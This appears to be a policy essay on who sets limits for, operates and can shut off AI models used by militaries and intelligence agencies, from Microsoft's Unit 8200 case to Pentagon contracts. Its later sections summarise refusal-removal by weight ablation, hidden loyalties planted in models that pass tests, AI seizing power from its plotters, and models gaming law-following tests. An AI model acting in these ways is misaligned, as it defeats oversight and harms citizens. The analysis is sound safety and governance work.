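In May 2025, after an earlier review that included interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people (Microsoft, 2025). The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied. Those gaps do not explain why the review missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own servers.

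A better explanation is that Microsoft did not look at what its customer had stored, and that employees who knew more did not tell headquarters. The second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling after the August reports, did not examine the customer's content either. Its investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show that a customer is renting an enormous amount of storage, but not whose calls are in it. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, credited the newspaper with sources whose information Microsoft could not access because of privacy commitments it had itself made to customers.

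*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the human rights research group IHRB, reports that some of Microsoft's staff in Israel were veterans of the unit and appeared to understand the project's purpose. It adds that senior executives faced the possibility that these employees had concealed information from the first review. An intelligence source told +972 that it was easy to guess what the unit wanted to store, since it had told Microsoft's local executives that it was running out of space for audio files.

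This suggests a risk in the American arrangements that rely on cleared engineers. OpenAI's engineers may work inside military commands, and Anthropic's have reportedly worked inside the NSA. They can report misuse to their employers only if secrecy rules allow it and they are willing to. A company may choose former intelligence officers for these jobs because they already have clearances and know the work, but they may be more loyal to the agency than to the company's usage policy.

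### What Microsoft withdrew and what the unit could do next

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Its final report on the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI services such as translation to the Israeli defense ministry.

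The unit had seven weeks' warning. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

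*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that their operations had suffered no damage. A document in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023, suggests that the backup was incomplete. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of calls on his phone lines. The Shin Bet told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt authentication of the recordings, and no ruling had been reported. The Yeshiva World is a small outlet, but it attributes the account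 to court filings. If the account is right, the shutdown hindered a prosecution that Microsoft may never have considered, while the unit probably kept most of its archive.

Microsoft's leverage was limited because Israel had other suppliers, some with weaker rights to suspend service. In Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal, Google and Amazon agreed not to suspend Israel's service even if it broke their terms of use, according to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. A company that suspended service anyway would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. If Unit 8200 moved its recordings to Amazon under that contract, Amazon would have less power to stop the surveillance than Microsoft had. It is not publicly known where the recordings ended up.

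The Pentagon could fairly cite the Microsoft case as evidence that a supplier may cut off a security agency. It is better evidence than anything the department produced about Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot shut down once it is on a classified network. NSPM-11, which bars suppliers from disabling AI that troops depend on, has a similar purpose to the Nimbus terms.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, thinks companies sometimes have to act as a check on governments because courts tend to defer to them on security. But he asks how well companies can judge such cases. He also predicts that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if shutdowns become common.

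The first part of his argument is persuasive for Unit 8200, because no Israeli institution is known to have stopped the project. But Microsoft acted only after journalists found what its own review had missed. A supplier that can stop a service but can't see how a customer uses it will usually act late, and it may cut off legitimate work along with the abuse. If OpenAI's company-run classifiers work as the company describes, they would let it block a single forbidden request instead of stopping the whole service.

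The general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary has since left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported in June that the company would tighten its controls on work for national security agencies. It plans to review such contracts more closely before signing them and to re-examine how it manages security clearances outside the United States. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These steps should help Microsoft refuse bad contracts and learn of engineers' concerns, but they do not let it inspect what customers have stored.

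### Mistral's models on French state machines

A government can avoid being cut off by a foreign supplier or its government if it buys software at home and runs it itself. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 would have cut off any allied ministry that relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whatever Anthropic wanted.

France had chosen a domestic supplier well before that. In March 2025 its military AI agency, AMIAD, signed an accord with Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces said the goal was technological leadership and sovereignty for French defense. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

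AMIAD oversees the agreement, which covers Mistral's models, software and services. The armed forces, the ministry's directorates and affiliated public bodies may use them, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). One of those bodies is the Atomic Energy Commission, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads.

Mistral said its technology would run entirely on France's own systems rather than on foreign or commercial clouds, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. Unless the ministry connects Mistral to those systems, the company has no more technical access to its technology there than Anthropic has to Claude Gov.

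TechRepublic also describes the ministry as free to adapt the tools to changing needs. That could mean anything from rewriting a model's standing instructions to retraining its weights, and public accounts of the agreement do not specify which. The difference would matter greatly if, for example, a model refused a French officer's request to rank bridges for an air strike. If AMIAD's engineers had usable weights and the right to retrain them, they could remove the refusal themselves. Otherwise they would have to ask Mistral for a new version, and the company could object.

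The partnership already extends beyond office software. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (April 2026) lists robotics and embedded systems among their joint research topics. An embedded model runs inside a device, a kind of installation that OpenAI says its Pentagon contract rules out. Embedded models can do harmless jobs, such as translating speech on a soldier's radio, and Mistral's announcement does not mention autonomous weapons. But with an embedded model, the ministry would not depend on a cloud connection that Mistral or anyone else could cut.

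Mistral has some bargaining power. The Pentagon could replace Claude with models from three other American developers, but France has no other domestic developer of comparable standing. If the ministry replaced Mistral with an American company, it would give up much of the independence it was paying for. Mistral could therefore insist on limits before delivering a new model or renewing the agreement in late 2028. It may not want to, since the French state is both an important customer and its regulator. Mistral is not publicly known to have set any limits like Anthropic's two.

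Because the models run on state machines, Mistral can negotiate over future models but probably cannot discover or interrupt misuse of the current ones. Any check on daily use has to come from French institutions, and AMIAD, which oversees the agreement, belongs to the ministry that uses the models. For American agencies, the French case suggests that who runs the machines matters more than the supplier's nationality. Buying from a domestic company protects a government from foreign orders, but it does not let the company see how officials use the models.

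### Military use of open-weight models

Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, and a government that has downloaded them can keep using them even if it falls out with the company. Meta gave US agencies and contractors working on national security a similar option on 4 November 2024, when it opened its Llama models to them as an exception to its usage policy, which prohibited military work and espionage. Scale AI's Defense Llama was one of the first results. In September 2025 Meta extended the permission to several American allies, including France.

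The permission gave these users a legal right to use the models in ways that anyone already could in practice. Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot from an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it could not take back a model the researchers had already downloaded.

The refusals a developer trains into an open model are also easy to remove. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged the numbers a model computes internally over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. When they altered the weights to prevent activity along that direction, the model mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all its other abilities. The method worked on 13 open chat models. The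 Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", but an agency that holds a model's weights can make that change itself.

In return, people outside the agency can examine the same base model. If a traveler sued because an open model helped a border agency label them a security risk, a court's expert could download the model and give it 5,000 pairs of invented passenger records, each pair differing only in the passenger's name, to see whether the risk scores change. A congressional committee or a university laboratory could run the same test without a security clearance. Nobody can do this with Claude Gov unless Anthropic or the government provides access.

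The test is less informative if the agency has retrained its copy. Outsiders can run Llama 3, but they can't run Defense Llama because Scale AI has not published its changes. A judge could order the agency to disclose a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file. If it matched the public model's hash, the expert would know that the agency had not altered the weights. If it didn't match, the expert would know that the files differ but not how they differ.

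Outsiders can use an exact copy of a model to learn how it responds to a given prompt, but not what officials have asked it. If an agency used Llama to write files on journalists, outsiders could confirm that the model can do this, but they would need the agency's logs to learn that it had happened. Open weights make it possible for courts and legislatures to test a model when they review its military use, but none is publicly known to have done so.

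The Pentagon may come to rely more on open-weight models. Its May 2026 agreements for classified networks included NVIDIA, which publishes such models, and Reflection, which has said it will. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon would not need a clause forbidding the developer to interfere, because the developer would have no means of doing so. The Pentagon would still need people who can retrain and run the model, so contractors such as Scale AI could gain some of the influence that developers lose.

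The main drawback of open models is that they have generally been less capable than the best closed ones. The gap may matter little for translating documents or summarizing reports, but it can matter a great deal for finding flaws in software, as the NSA's choice of Mythos suggests. An agency that wants the strongest model available may still have to depend on a supplier that can withhold the next one.

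## How many people can direct these systems

Well over a million people can ask a military AI model a question, but very few of them can change what the model refuses or decide who else may use it. Three groups are easy to confuse: users, who may send requests to a model; operators, who have the technical ability to change it, replace it or switch it off; and deciders, who have the authority to set its limits and choose who gets it.

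In the invented coast guard case, the analyst who wants files on journalists is a user, the cloud company's staff are operators, and the director is a decider who may never have typed a prompt. The cloud company's staff could shut the model down, but doing so without the director's order would probably lose them the contract. The groups can overlap, especially in a small unit where one officer both approves accounts and maintains the server.

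### Users of GenAI.mil

On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the unclassified portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The department had roughly 80,000 users of generative AI when Trump's second term began.

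Some published figures do not match their descriptions. In February OpenAI described the portal as "used by 3 million" people, which is roughly the number eligible to use it and almost three times the number who had. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* put daily users at 1.5 million. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the same figure from Emil Michael in June but did not call them daily users, and Mazol's later estimate of near-daily users was a third of that.

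Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure that is hard to reconcile with his, because it exceeds his total for everyone who had ever used the portal. His total may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the count had already reached almost 1.7 million by early July. Or the weekly figure may count people twice if they used both Gemini and ChatGPT. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried the portal, but that does not make them users of classified AI.

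### Users on classified networks

No count of the people who use frontier models on classified networks appears to be public. The closest figure is for Palantir's Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's statement that about 50,000 people used Maven in January and more than 100,000 by September. That figure probably includes people who use Maven only on unclassified networks, or who look at its maps without prompting a language model, and it leaves out other classified systems, such as those at the NSA.

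The number is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get Maven accounts for their authorized personnel since 1 October. Mazol also said the department would spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which admit only people cleared for a particular project.

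Doubling the number of users does not double the number of people who control the system, though users do exercise power through it. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The officers who approved those strikes affected other people's lives far more directly than an engineer who adjusts a model's refusals. But their authority to order strikes comes from their command, and they would still have it without Maven.

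### Operators

There is no public count of operators either. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, so Palantir's employees presumably do much of the technical work. Claude Gov's operators included cloud providers, the contractors whose platforms included it, and any Anthropic engineers the department gave access to.

Operators can cut off a model very quickly when people reach it through a website or chat window. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff from using Claude, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The General Services Administration announced the same day that it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it offers to other agencies. A few administrators could probably have made both changes in an afternoon. The Pentagon needed months because contractors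 had built Claude into other software.

Mazol wants Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program under which the government would own data centers and contractors would operate them. He said the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. It could do so in its own data centers if it had the model's weights and the right to retrain it. The department would then gain some of the developer's power to set the model's behavior.

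### The American deployments compared

In the table, "documented" means a court finding, an official document or statements from both sides support the entry. "Reported" means the entry rests on press accounts or one party's description of its own arrangement.

| Deployment | Sets behavior | Grants access | Observes use | Can stop use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Gov at the Pentagon, until October 2026 | Anthropic, before delivery (documented) | The Pentagon and its contractors (documented) | The Pentagon and its contractors, not Anthropic (documented) | The Pentagon and its contractors, not Anthropic (documented) |
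| OpenAI's models on classified networks | OpenAI (reported) | The Pentagon, with a new agreement needed for the NSA (reported) | The Pentagon and cleared OpenAI staff (reported) | The Pentagon, and OpenAI through its classifiers (reported) |
| Google's models on classified networks | Google, which must adjust filters on request (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | The Pentagon, with no veto for Google (reported) |
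| xAI's models on classified networks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | The three developers (reported) | The Pentagon (documented) | Unknown | The Pentagon, which runs the portal (documented) |
| Mythos at the NSA | Anthropic, whose engineers adapt it there (reported) | Anthropic, within limits set by the Commerce Department (documented) | The NSA and, in part, Anthropic's engineers (reported) | Anthropic, at least for Mythos 5 (reported) |
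| OpenAI's models in Microsoft's top-secret cloud | OpenAI (reported) | The intelligence agencies (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scale AI's Defense Llama | Scale AI (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 32 entries, seven are documented, 13 are reported and 12 are unknown. Four of the documented entries concern Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has stopped using. None of the 12 entries for OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified networks is documented. These companies are not necessarily in Anthropic's old position, because OpenAI describes a quite different arrangement.

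Even for GenAI.mil, it is unclear who can read what users write. The Department of War (2026) has published rough totals of prompts, but it could have counted them without reading them.

### Whose consent it takes to lift a restriction

Each organization in the table may contain one decision-maker or many. Suppose that in 2025 an intelligence unit wanted Claude Gov to write files on 50,000 Americans, using location records its agency had bought, and that the department's lawyers considered this legal. The unit would have needed approval from its own chain of command. Anthropic would also have had to change its usage policy or grant an exception, because the policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. The contractor whose platform carried Claude had agreed to that policy, so it would have had to accept the new terms too, though it had little reason to oppose terms that gave its customer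 more freedom.

Lifting the restriction required two outside companies to consent, and only Anthropic was likely to refuse. If Claude still declined the task because of its training, the unit would also have had to wait for a new version.

Perhaps very few people at Anthropic made the decision. Amodei negotiated the limits by email and publicly refused to drop the last two. The district court's order does not say whether he needed the board's approval. According to Michael, whose account is disputed, a phone call to the company could have been enough to get an exception.

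If the contract contains an "all lawful purposes" clause and no other limits, the unit does not need any company's consent to the new use. It still needs approval from its chain of command and a favorable opinion from the department's lawyers, all of whom ultimately answer to the defense secretary. A developer can hinder the new use by training its model to refuse, but the unit may be able to switch to another developer's model.

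In its actual contract, OpenAI accepted the clause but then added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data, so this unit would probably need OpenAI to amend the contract. A commander who wanted a model to direct a weapon without human approval might need Hegseth's help but no company's consent, because OpenAI's weapons clause depends partly on department policy, which Hegseth can rewrite.

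The unit could also have asked Claude for the files without telling Anthropic, because the contract required consent but did not physically block the request. Only a trained refusal or a reluctance to breach the contract would have stopped the unit. An "all lawful purposes" clause removes the contractual reason for reluctance.

### Who excluded Anthropic

The Northern District of California identified five officials whose decisions produced the measures it reviewed:

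- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation, announced a boycott by military contractors and signed the final decision.
- Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the risk memorandum.
- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joined in recommending the designation.
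- The department's chief information officer made the same recommendation and then told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products.

The court's order gives only the titles of the last two.

Of the five people who took part, Hegseth and Trump appear to have made the decision, while the other three helped to justify it or carry it out. Hegseth announced on a Friday that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and the memorandum and the recommendation followed on Monday and Tuesday. Judge Lin observed that Hegseth had not asked his staff to "consider" or "determine" whether a designation was justified. Trump's part was also essential, because the statute Hegseth cited did not let Hegseth exclude the company from other agencies.

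It is unclear whether any one of those three could have prevented the designation. Hegseth had gone ahead without the required assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. If the chief information officer had refused to sign, Hegseth might have ignored that requirement too, or asked someone else. A refusal would still have hurt the government in court, as the missing assessment did.

More than five people probably influenced the decision. The government compiled the administrative record, which contains mostly formal documents and is unlikely to include a conversation between Trump and an adviser. For the separate exclusion under the 2018 supply chain act, the D.C. Circuit lists Hegseth as the only individual respondent.

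### Refusal, delay and removal

The few people who give the orders would have less power than these counts suggest if their subordinates often refused, but there is little sign of that in the Anthropic case. Eight of the civilian bodies that Anthropic sued, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered an end to their use of its products, most of them within hours. Five more, including NASA, took steps that Lin did not consider final. The remaining four, including the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts, apparently did nothing, perhaps because they had no Anthropic products to remove. Lin's account mentions no one who objected. One internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and gave the president's order as the reason.

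Agencies did not always keep complying. NASA cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services around the start of March, but according to news reports cited by the court, it was starting to use Mythos around mid-April. By then Lin had temporarily blocked Trump's order. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, also adopted Mythos while his separate exclusion of Anthropic was still in force. Either some officials could work around that exclusion or Hegseth approved of their doing so.

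Delay had more effect than refusal. The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Claude, though apparently because the model was hard to replace. A cloud company or contractor could delay a decision on purpose and blame technical problems, and officials might find it hard to prove otherwise.

Government lawyers helped limit the damage, but only afterward. At a hearing, they refused to agree to an injunction against the contractor boycott, but they later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order it.

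Removing officials is even slower. Trump can dismiss Hegseth and the other three officials, voters can choose a different president at the next election, and Congress can impeach officials or change the statutes they rely on. These powers make decision-makers accountable and may lead them to act more carefully, but they don't require anyone else to consent when a decision is made. A new defense secretary would also inherit contracts with "all lawful purposes" clauses, and might want to keep them.

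Many other people took a position on the exclusion but had no vote on it. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including one on behalf of 149 former judges and another from retired senior military officers, while only one supported the government. Two of the three judges still upheld the exclusion.

Companies can concentrate decisions as much as governments do. Google's leaders signed their agreement with the Pentagon despite the open letter from employees, and Anthropic turned off two models worldwide within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. Before 2026, Amodei and perhaps a few colleagues could keep two restrictions in the contract against the wishes of elected officials, and people outside the company could do little about it.

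The number of people therefore changed only modestly, since only a few executives at one company lost a veto. Those executives' independence from the government probably matters more than their number. Trump can replace any of the other four officials who refuses, so the five may together amount to a single veto. Amodei, by contrast, could refuse Hegseth and keep his job. A lawful use that Anthropic's policy prohibited once needed independent approval from both the government and the company, and now needs only the government's. OpenAI's safeguards may restore a second independent decision for some uses, if they work as the company describes.

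### The missing facts that matter most

The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract could change these counts more than any other missing document. If the section lets OpenAI block requests on classified networks without the department's approval, OpenAI has a stronger veto than Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic could only object to a use after learning of it. If the department must approve every change to the classifiers, OpenAI's control depends largely on the officials whose requests OpenAI is supposed to check.

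The terms of xAI's agreement matter nearly as much, because OpenAI's veto has little effect if analysts can take blocked requests to Grok.

It is also unclear who chooses the models inside Maven. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March that Maven become a formal, permanent program, and Stanley's office runs it. That office was recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and its website now lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). In November the Pentagon would not confirm who Maven's program director was. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

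If the program director can decide alone which model answers which requests, that one person, whom the public can't identify, may be able to loosen the limits for more than 100,000 users by switching models. If Stanley or Feinberg must approve each switch, the program director is closer to an operator.

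## Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

There is no public evidence that anyone has used a government-only model to plan or attempt a seizure of power. The fear is that the few people who direct these systems could use more capable ones to do so. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organization Forethought published in April 2025.

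### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Anyone who wants to take over a country illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could do the work of many of these people once it outperforms top human experts in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. A leader with such systems would need fewer collaborators and could ignore everyone else's objections. They think this could happen in three ways:

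- **Loyalty to an individual:** A head of state openly replaces officers and officials with AI systems that obey one person, even when an order is illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty:** Someone involved in training a model secretly makes it serve them. The model passes its tests and behaves normally until it has a chance to help. If it also helps to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people have abilities that others lack, such as breaking into the phones of everyone who might organize against them. Their opponents have no comparable system with which to notice or respond.

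These dangers can reinforce one another. For example, if only a few officials can use a model, few people can test it for a hidden loyalty.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about governments that rely on AI agents, describing a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny. Officials who violate someone's rights may also face prosecution, which an AI system does not fear for itself.

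Plotters who relied on AI would also be at risk from it. Once they had removed the people who might disobey them, few people would be left to monitor the AI, and a system that was not really loyal to them could take power for itself.

### Amodei's essay and his company's stake

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies much of this reasoning to democracies. They normally have safeguards that keep their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the population, but he thinks AI could get around these because it takes so few people to operate. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

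He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He wants great care with autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, which democracies may need to defend themselves. Anthropic's contractual limits for the Pentagon differed slightly in that they banned lethal autonomous warfare and did not specifically mention propaganda.

One of his examples is a government that records every conversation people have in public. He thinks this would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but with AI the government could transcribe them all and estimate how loyal most citizens are. He wants new civil liberties legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

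Amodei had a stake in the argument, since his company, Anthropic, was negotiating with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons when he published the essay. He also argues that AI companies should supply democratic governments and that nobody should sell advanced chips to the Chinese government. These policies would help Anthropic's business and hinder its Chinese competitors. But he lists AI companies among the possible threats and thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for them. The argument about how few people are needed to operate AI does not depend on his motives, and people with no stake in Anthropic have made it too.

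### What today's models can do without willing staff

The models that agencies already use can replace analysts much better than they can replace soldiers. They can search intercepted messages, rank targets and find flaws in software. But in the war with Iran, officers still approved the strikes that Maven helped plan, and the military needed crews to carry them out.

Suppose a president wanted to detain 500 political opponents on the night before an election. Three officials with a capable model could perhaps identify them, work out where they sleep and draft the paperwork within a few days. But at four officers per arrest, the president would still need 2,000 people willing to carry out a plainly illegal order, as well as jailers.

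Replacing the analysts would still remove an important safeguard, because they would learn of the plan before the officers did. If 50 analysts worked on it and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 92%. With three analysts, it would be about 14%. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, and people who fear or admire the same boss often don't. Still, reducing the number of people involved may be dangerous even if those who remain are no more loyal than before.

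Some ways of gaining power need hardly any force. The same three officials could compile embarrassing files on members of Congress and tell a few of them about the files. Amodei raises the possibility that someone could take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment when others would know to respond. So AI can currently replace most of the people needed to watch opponents, some of those needed to hack them, and few of those needed to arrest them.

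### Whether the government has a stronger model than everyone else

Most government-only versions are not known to be more capable than the models the public can buy, and GenAI.mil has sometimes been less useful. Mythos gave the NSA an advantage, but Anthropic also provided it to many companies and to the NSA's British counterparts. AI developers have kept still stronger models for themselves, so any exclusive access to the most capable models appears to belong to them rather than to the security agencies.

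An agency can have an exclusive capability without an exclusive model if it has data that nobody else has. An opposition party could use the same model as an intelligence agency, but it would not have millions of intercepted phone calls to search. Unit 8200 built its archive of Palestinians' calls on a commercial cloud that many other customers could rent. Comparing models alone may therefore understate a government's surveillance advantage over the people it watches.

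A short lead in capability also matters more for seizing power than for finding software flaws, because the advantage in finding flaws fades once others catch up. Plotters who used a month's head start to remove their opponents from office would not have to reinstate them when the lead ended. But the plotters would have to be ready to act when the model arrived, and Mythos found flaws in computer systems, which is much less than it would take to control a government.

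### Whether tuning for fewer refusals removes a check

A model that refuses to help with a power grab could partly replace an official who would have refused. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 public models, half American and half Chinese, refuse such requests. In each of its 576 requests, a user wanted to gain power, to make someone else lose it, or to gain it by taking it from someone else ("power grabbing"). No request specified a method, so a model could not be refusing because the user proposed violence, for example.

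On average, the models refused about 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% of power grabs. For power grabs, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the victim was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society, so even then the average model helped, at least in part, more often than it refused. The researchers asked for advice in a single message and switched off the models' reasoning, so models that spend hours carrying out a task might behave differently.

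Individual models refused between 1% and 35% of the power-related requests. Those that refused power grabs most often also tended to refuse the control requests, which did not shift power to anyone but raised other concerns. A model's tendency to refuse seems to be largely general, so tuning it to refuse less overall might also make it more willing to help with power grabs. But this is only a correlation between models, and a developer may be able to change one kind of refusal without changing the others, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Gov and classified documents. Martorell and colleagues did not test any government version.

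Some tuning is easy to justify. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of questions about military law, found that outright refusals were rare. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six questions, or 1.1%, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine, or 1.7%. But the refusals tended to involve questions such as when troops may attack and how they must treat detainees. A soldier who cannot get an answer about how to treat prisoners may be more likely to mistreat one. A military customer could also point out that PowerBench found the models slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others.

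A model's refusal is not a full substitute for an officer's. An officer who refuses can also warn colleagues, talk to an inspector general or testify later. A model on an isolated network can usually only decline, and the user can then reword the request or try another model. Because every copy has the same weights, wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on the others, while the same excuse is unlikely to persuade all of 2,000 officers.

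### Reasons to doubt the danger

The Pentagon buys from several developers, and well over a million people use their models, which makes exclusivity harder to maintain. Having several suppliers is also a good defense against hidden loyalties, since a hidden loyalty in one developer's models would not automatically spread to its competitors' models. It helps much less against an official who misuses an ordinary model inside a secret program, because users do not see one another's prompts and the official could pick the model that refuses least.

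Another reply is that elected officials and their appointees answer to voters, Congress and the courts. State and local officials run American elections, and a model at the Pentagon cannot replace those officials. Judges can also still overrule the president and the defense secretary, as Judge Lin did on a matter they had described as national security. But that case reached court because Anthropic knew it had a reason to sue, and judges cannot rule on secret files they don't know exist. If the files are about the judges themselves, they may hesitate to rule even after they find out.

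Defenders of government control can fairly argue that control of an AI company is no more widely shared than control of the Pentagon. A few executives may decide what a model will do for millions of people, and a hidden loyalty would be easiest to plant at the company that trains the model. Amodei considers companies less of a threat than China's government, democracies with advanced AI, or undemocratic countries with large data centers, mainly because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Companies also have no army or police force. Even people who distrust the executives can want them to have a veto, because misusing a model is harder when a company and a government must both agree. That protection fails if the two conspire or if the government can punish the company for refusing.

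The hardest objection to answer is that foreign rivals will build these systems anyway. Amodei agrees that democracies must be able to defend themselves against autocracies that use AI. O'Keefe and colleagues expect competition to push even a hesitant federal government toward AI agents. However, a country can use AI against a foreign army without letting a few officials use it against its own citizens. Amodei would let democracies defend themselves with AI in any way that does not make them resemble the autocracies they oppose.

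That rule may be hard to follow in a fast race. Amodei worries that AI will help build its own successors, which could let the leading country pull far ahead. He wants a coalition of democracies to lead and relies on legal limits to prevent abuses at home. But if one of those democracies pulled far ahead, its officials would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. The race is a good reason to develop capable systems, but it also makes domestic safeguards more urgent.

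### Models that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse illegal actions. They contrast this "law-following AI" with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it could get their boss into trouble.

Their main example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. The state might be immune from the suit, so the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

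One proposal would have officials test whether a government AI agent follows the law before deploying it, and allow it into sensitive roles only if it reached a minimum score. Its proponents think lawsuits would come too late or be too weak to control government AI, though they suggest Congress could also let people sue the United States if they were harmed by a government AI agent that broke the law. They are skeptical of banning government AI altogether, since it could improve public services and the government may need it to oversee private AI.

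Law-following AI would help most against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to arrest 500 opponents, but it would do little about dangerous orders that are lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a human does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. If recording everyone's public conversations is legal, a law-following model could transcribe them all and rank the speakers by loyalty. The "all lawful purposes" clause would also allow this.

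Someone also has to decide what the law means. Suppose a Pentagon lawyer tells the model that an operation is legal. If the model always accepts the lawyer's opinion, the executive branch is judging itself, but if the model relies on its own reading, it may refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. The best models in *ARMOR 2025* averaged 95.4% accuracy, which is high but still means an error in about one case in 20. O'Keefe and colleagues think law has an advantage over ethics because it has procedures for settling disputes, but those procedures usually involve courts, which seldom see classified operations in time.

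It may be difficult to tell whether a model follows the law or has only learned to pass the test. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents often find ways to satisfy a measurement without serving its purpose. An agent could, for example, learn to avoid only the kinds of lawbreaking that its examiners look for. O'Keefe, Winter and dozens of other researchers discussed law-following AI at a 2025 workshop, and the proceedings (2026) are appropriately cautious in calling it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

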